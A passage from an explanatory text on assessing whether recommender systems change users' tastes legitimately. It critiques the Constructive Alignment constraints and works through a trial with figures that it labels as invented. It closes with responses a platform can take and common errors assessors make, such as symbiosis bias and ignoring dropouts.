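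## Combining the tests in one assessment

Whoever judges a change in someone's tastes will find that the tests disagree. A strict limit on how far a feed may change people's tastes would rule out Carla's new love of running, while Dev's contempt would pass if the only test were whether he is content. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, combines several of the tests by using them as limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's life.

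### The tests as limits on a system

The model follows a person step by step. At step t, xₜ is the state of the world, bₜ is what the person believes about it, and θₜ is what the person prefers. Preferences here have four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values), so they are more than a disposition to like or choose one thing over another. The system's action is aₜ, such as its choice of the next clip, and mₜ is the setting that designers control, such as autoplay. Separating aₜ from mₜ helps an assessor work out whether Ben stays up late because of the ranking or because the next clip starts by itself.

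The whole sequence, up to a final step T, is the trajectory τ. The system looks for the policy with the highest estimated well-being over τ, but it may choose only among policies that meet five constraints. (Kanwal and Tran call the constraints "meta-preferences", although they are limits that designers set and not the user's own wishes about their preferences.)

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers:

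J_coh = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far the layers disagree about what to do in situation sₜ, which consists of the world and the person's beliefs. The factor γ can give later disagreement less weight, and ε_coh is the most total disagreement that designers tolerate. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is one suggested measure. It is 0 when two layers would lead to identical choices and 1 bit when their choices would never overlap. If Ben's wants would lead him to an outrage clip 80% of the time and his commitments only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.40 bits. If both layers would lead Dev to a hostile post 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.

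This sum includes conflict that the system did not cause. Carla wished in January that she liked running, so her total would grow at every step even if the app left her alone.

*Reflective endorsement* limits regret:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory, judged by their final preferences θ_T. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative.

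*Bounded influence* compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Here d is a measure of distance, B is a budget for the total divergence, and δ_max limits the divergence at any one step.

*Epistemic integrity*, the rule against adding to factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences, becomes a limit on the average error at each step:

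E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

This constraint compares people with their earlier selves, so it needs no baseline policy. But a system could fail it because a user heard a false rumour from a neighbour. Kanwal and Tran give no inequality for the last constraint, *empowerment*, which protects people's future options.

### Endorsement after a successful manipulation

Suppose a feed has turned Dev against the out-group and he is glad of it. A feed without the hostile posts was available, but it would have been worse by his final preferences. His dissatisfaction is therefore zero, and the feed meets the endorsement constraint however small ε_refl is. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that maximising reward as judged by final preferences gives "carte blanche for influence incentives". A constraint is somewhat safer than an objective, because the system gains nothing by pushing dissatisfaction below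 the tolerance. But if the system's best plan would leave someone with a dissatisfaction of 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.1, it can still meet the constraint without changing the plan, by changing the person's preferences until their dissatisfaction falls to 0.1.

The inner coherence test doesn't detect this, because Dev's wants and commitments agree. The epistemic integrity test detects it only if the posts misled him. If he checked his facts, the bound on influence has to provide most of the protection.

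That bound does prevent large conversions. If Dev's liking for hostile posts would have been 0.20 under the baseline and the feed raises it to 0.60, the gap of 0.40 exceeds a δ_max of 0.20, however pleased he is. θ includes his values, so if the system won his approval by changing them, that change would also count toward the limit, provided that designers measured it.

But like the score D, the bound can miss a change if the baseline feed is also full of hostile posts. A small push, well within the limit, may also be enough for a nearly indifferent person to start approving.

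The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran introduce δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the gap between two policies at a single moment. A feed could open the permitted gap of 0.20 in one week, while a gap of 0.25 that took ten years to develop would break the limit. To limit speed, designers would have to compare the gap at one step with the gap at the next. The formula also averages before it compares the policies, so if a feed were equally likely to make Dev 0.3 more or 0.3 less hostile, his average would stay the same and Δ would be zero.

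The bound would rule out Carla's change if it were as large as Dev's. A policy has to meet every constraint, so her wholehearted endorsement cannot make up for a gap above δ_max.

Constructive Alignment is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments with it. They leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure conflict, regret, distance and error, which baseline to use, and how large each tolerance should be. They describe these choices as partly normative, so data alone cannot settle them. A company that set B for its own ranker would be deciding how much it may change its users. It would be better for a regulator or a citizens' panel to set the tolerances before a trial begins, with the company supplying the measurements. Kanwal and Tran also say that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, which would justify a tighter budget for a feed that people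 watch for hours than for a recipe app.

### An invented trial

The figures in this example are invented. A video platform wants to replace its ranker. It recruits four groups of 3,000 users who resemble Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev as they were in January. It randomly assigns a third of each group to the new ranker, a third to the old one, and a third to a chronological feed for 12 weeks.

The platform measures liking outside the feed by repeatedly offering everyone the same pairs of test clips and recording how often they choose the content in question. It also asks people beforehand whether they would like to enjoy that content more. At week 12, it asks whether they approve of how their taste has changed, and it asks again after they have spent a month without the app. The percentages are for users of the new ranker.

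| Group and content | Liking at start | New ranker, week 12 | Old ranker, week 12 | Wanted the change | Approve at week 12 | Approve after a month away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, jazz | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| Ben, outrage clips | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| Carla, running videos | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Dev, hostile posts | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 5% | 80% | 75% |

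Most of Ana's group had no view beforehand, while most of Dev's group said they would hate to enjoy such posts.

The platform also finds that members of Ben's group who use the new ranker sleep 25 minutes less a night than those who use the old one, and more often miss the bedtimes they set for themselves. The new ranker showed them 70% of their outrage clips after 11 p.m. In Carla's group, users of the new ranker exercise for 50 minutes more a week than users of the old one.

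In Dev's group, the average guess at the percentage of out-group members with a criminal record rose from 8% to 20%, when the true figure is 3%. The share of posts about the out-group that showed its members behaving decently fell from 30% to 4%. Asked to choose between two equally suitable tenants, people on the new ranker picked the one from the out-group 38% of the time, compared with 44% on the old ranker and 49% on the chronological feed.

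### Where the tests disagree

The platform assigned the feeds at random, so it can attribute all four differences in liking to the change of ranker. The other tests give mixed results. In the table, a flag means the group fails the test. The limit on the shift is 0.20, and the threshold for each survey question is half.

| Test | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, compared with the old ranker | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
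| Wanted beforehand | Unclear | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Approved at week 12 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approved after a month away | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Choices fit the person's own aims | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Ranker has no incentive to shift tastes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| No exploited weakness or one-sided exposure | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Factual beliefs no worse | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
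| Still explores other subjects | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Good for the user | Pass | Flag | Pass | Unclear |
| No serious harm to others | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Approval at week 12 cannot separate the groups, because all four pass that test. The incentive test cannot separate them either, because the platform uses the same ranker for everyone and trained it on watch time over several weeks.

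Ana's and Dev's groups look alike in the surveys taken after the trial. Approval is high in both and hardly falls after a month away. At least 65% of Ana's group and 75% of Dev's approve of a change they had not said they wanted. In earlier answers, Ana's group had no view and Dev's was opposed, but that alone is a weak reason to treat them differently, since people can be wrong to oppose a change. The evidence about exposure, beliefs and tenants gives much better reasons.

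Time away is more informative about Ben's group, whose approval halves from 60% to 30%. This suggests that the feed was helping to sustain their approval. An assessor should also repeat the clip test after the month. If liking has fallen back to 0.25, some people may simply have lost interest because they no longer have the taste.

Counting flags would be a mistake. Ben's group has seven and Dev's has five, but several of Ben's reflect the single problem that people stay up later than they want to. Another sleep survey would give his group an eighth flag without revealing any new harm. Dev's flags include harm to tenants who never used the app, which no number of passes on other tests can offset for them.

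### Changing the baseline and the tolerance

At week 12, average liking on the chronological feed was 0.50 for jazz in Ana's group, 0.22 for outrage clips in Ben's, 0.27 for running in Carla's and 0.20 for hostile posts in Dev's. Ana's group follows many musicians, so its chronological feed was full of jazz. The next table shows how far liking under the new ranker exceeds each baseline.

| Baseline | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
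|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking at the start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Old ranker | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chronological feed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With a limit of 0.20, the starting baseline flags all four groups. Using the old ranker as the baseline flags every group except Dev's, and using the chronological feed flags every group except Ana's. Dev's group passes against the old ranker because that ranker was already promoting hostile posts.

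The verdicts also depend on the limit. Against the old ranker, a limit of 0.05 flags every group, 0.28 flags only Ben's and Carla's, and 0.35 flags none. Ben's and Carla's groups have the same gap as each other in every row, so no limit on the size of a shift can stop Ben's change and allow Carla's.

A budget for total divergence also depends on the length of the trial, so whoever sets B has to fix that length too. If the gap in Dev's group grew steadily from zero to 0.10, the 12 weekly gaps would add up to 0.65, well within a budget of 1.3. If the platform then ran the ranker for another 12 weeks and the gap stayed at 0.10, the total would reach 1.85, and the group would exceed the budget even though its tastes had stopped diverging.

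Whether a group passes the survey test depends just as much on the threshold. Ben's group passes at week 12 if the threshold is half and fails if it is two thirds. A threshold of 82% would give the seemingly ideal result of flagging Ben's and Dev's groups and passing the other two, but nobody would have picked that number without seeing the results. Publishing the thresholds before the trial prevents this kind of tuning.

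### Choosing a response

A platform can respond to different kinds of content separately, even when the same ranker handles them all.

| Pattern in the evidence | Response | Content in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| People wanted the change and still approve, with no serious harm | Release | Running videos |
| Few had a view beforehand, and approval lasts, with no serious harm | Ask consent | Jazz |
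| Approval fades, and the harm depends on the amount or the time of day | Cap | Outrage clips |
| The ranker gains from a shift that most people do not want | Penalise in training | Outrage clips |
| The change seriously harms other people, even if users approve | Withdraw | Ranking that promotes hostile posts |

Releasing the running videos would suit most of Carla's group, but a fifth of its members did not say they wanted the change. Those members should have an easy way to see fewer of the videos.

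For jazz, the platform could ask first, as Ashton and Franklin propose, and then keep to the answer. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for video feeds. Users write a title for a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and mark it "See More" or "Avoid". When too few matching clips have appeared recently, the system runs simulations in the background and steers the recommender towards more matching clips. This counteracts clicks and watching time, which tend to pull the feed away from what users asked for. Ana could use such a system to ask for jazz, and Ben to avoid clips of strangers being shamed.

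A cap might allow Ben's group two outrage clips after eleven at night, with more only on request. That would protect most of the group and leave room for the 15% who wanted this taste. Reminding people to go to bed can increase their use, even though it seems gentler than a cap. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and their responses to the reminders led it to show more. A platform that tries reminders on Ben's group should therefore measure sleep, and keep measuring it after the reminders stop.

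In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising the shift during training. This addresses the ranker's incentive to cause the shift, whereas a cap leaves that incentive in place. The penalty would also count against Carla's running videos if it applied to all content, so the platform should apply it only to content that has failed other tests.

Withdrawing the new ranker would not be enough for Dev's group. Under the old one, liking for hostile posts still rose to 0.35, compared with 0.20 on the chronological feed. The platform would have to find what both rankers have in common, perhaps a large weight on predicted replies, and stop using it for posts about the out-group. Even that might not restore earlier attitudes, since turning the algorithm off in the seven-week experiment on X had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

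If the platform cannot separate these kinds of content, it should hold back the whole ranker until it can. Carla's group would miss some running videos for a few months, which is a smaller loss than having an application for a home refused.

### Errors an assessor is likely to make

The sleep-reminder experiment also shows how easily an assessor can mistake a recommender's learning for a change in its users. In the invented trial, the sign of this error would be a rise in watching time with no change in people's choices among the test clips.

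Another error is to assume that the trial doesn't affect the comparison group. Platforms often train both rankers on everyone's data. If the new ranker gets people to watch more outrage clips, the old ranker learns from those responses and may show more of the clips to its own users. Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and found that it affected the estimates from a large trial on a global recommender. An assessor would see the comparison group's feed start to resemble the trial group's soon after the trial began. Symbiosis bias could explain some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.25 in Ben's comparison group, in which case the new ranker's true effect is larger than 0.30. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) discusses keeping the two groups' data apart, which removes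 the bias but has drawbacks. One, as Brennan and colleagues note, is that each algorithm has less data to learn from.

A 12-week result can also be a poor guide to the following year. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe how the appeal of something new can wear off, or engagement can grow as people get used to a product. They estimate these trends at Microsoft by tracking how the difference between trial and comparison groups changes over time. If the gap in Ben's group peaked in week 4 and has shrunk since, the final figure probably overstates the lasting effect, but if the gap is still widening in week 12, the trial ended too early.

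Other errors leave different traces:

- **Relying on averages.** If some people come to love a kind of content and others come to hate it, the average may barely move, but individual scores will spread out and may form two clusters.
- **Selecting on a chance low score.** A platform that recruits people because they scored low on one test will see many of them score higher next time anyway. The comparison groups will rise too, and a second test before the trial will reveal most of the rise.
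- **Creating opinions by asking about them.** In *Recommended Selves*, Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The first survey might similarly give Ana's group a view about jazz. To check, the platform can leave some users out of that survey and see whether their later answers differ.
- **Ignoring people who drop out.** Suppose only 70% of Ben's group completed the month away, and 30% of those approved. If everyone who dropped out disapproved, the true figure would be 21%. If they all approved, it would be 51%, and the group would narrowly pass.
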